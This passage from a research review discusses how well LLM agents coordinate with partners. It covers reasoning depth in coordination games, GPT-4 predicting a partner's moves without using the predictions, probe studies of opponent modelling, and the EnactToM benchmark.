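| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 29 | 97 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6 | 50 |

More reasoning about the partner therefore helped or harmed depending on how the partner reasoned. Two agents that both think one step ahead do as badly in the choice game as two that don't think about each other at all. This is a practical problem because giving every copy of a model the same instruction is likely to make them all reason to the same depth. The agents on the two roads behaved similarly, all switching when they had no information and all staying after the warning.

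Riedl's instruction may have been less risky because the agents also had different personalities, which gave them a reason to act differently. In the experiments by Mu and colleagues, the agents in equally deep pairs had little to distinguish them, and the researchers had set the randomness of the model's answers close to its minimum. When they increased the randomness and added a third option, equally deep pairs scored between 41 and 59 of the 75 possible points. Depth also matters less with three options because, whichever option one agent picks, the other agent can avoid a clash by picking either of the remaining two.

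Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's depth. It makes a prediction for each of the three depths and relies on the one that has been right most often. It scored at least 70 points with every partner of fixed depth, but two such agents scored 0 together because each kept adapting to the other in the same way. In another version, the agent chooses among the predictions at random, favouring those with better records. Two of these agents scored 68 together, so some randomness prevented a failure that further reasoning could not, as with the bar and the roads.

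### Predicting a partner and ignoring the prediction

Even a correct prediction helps only if the agent uses it. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play a game in which both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. Its partner alternated between the two options. When asked to predict its partner's moves, GPT-4 did so correctly from the fifth round on, yet it kept choosing the option it preferred and so failed to coordinate in half the rounds. It coordinated better, including with people, when the prompt asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

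Models newer than GPT-4 have similar problems. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes to read three open models' estimates of how an opponent would play. A simple program that chose the best response to the estimate would have earned more than the model did in about 95 percent of games. Llama 3.1 70B's own play achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random choice. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices but didn't reliably increase their earnings. One cause was that the models favoured whichever action was labelled "A". With GPT-5.4 mini, which the researchers could test only through its answers, the gap nearly closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

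Language models sometimes use information about a partner when choosing an action. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that, in most of the games tested, a model was more likely to choose the best action when it had correctly identified its opponent's strategy. The benefit was greatest when cooperating was the best action, because the model tended not to cooperate when it was unsure.

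The gap also appears in tasks more complex than choosing between two letters. *EnactToM*, a benchmark by Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), places agents in a simulated house where each has private information and can send only a few messages. On the harder set of tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered an average of 45 percent of questions about what their partners knew. The researchers generated these tasks from examples that recent models had mostly failed, so the result is only weak evidence of how models would perform on ordinary household tasks. On the easier set, the gap was reversed for two Gemini models, which completed tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly.

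Juneja and colleagues attributed 93 percent of a sample of the failures to breakdowns such as withholding information a partner needed or ignoring what the partner could not do. The pairs of coding agents in CooperBench often failed in similar ways.
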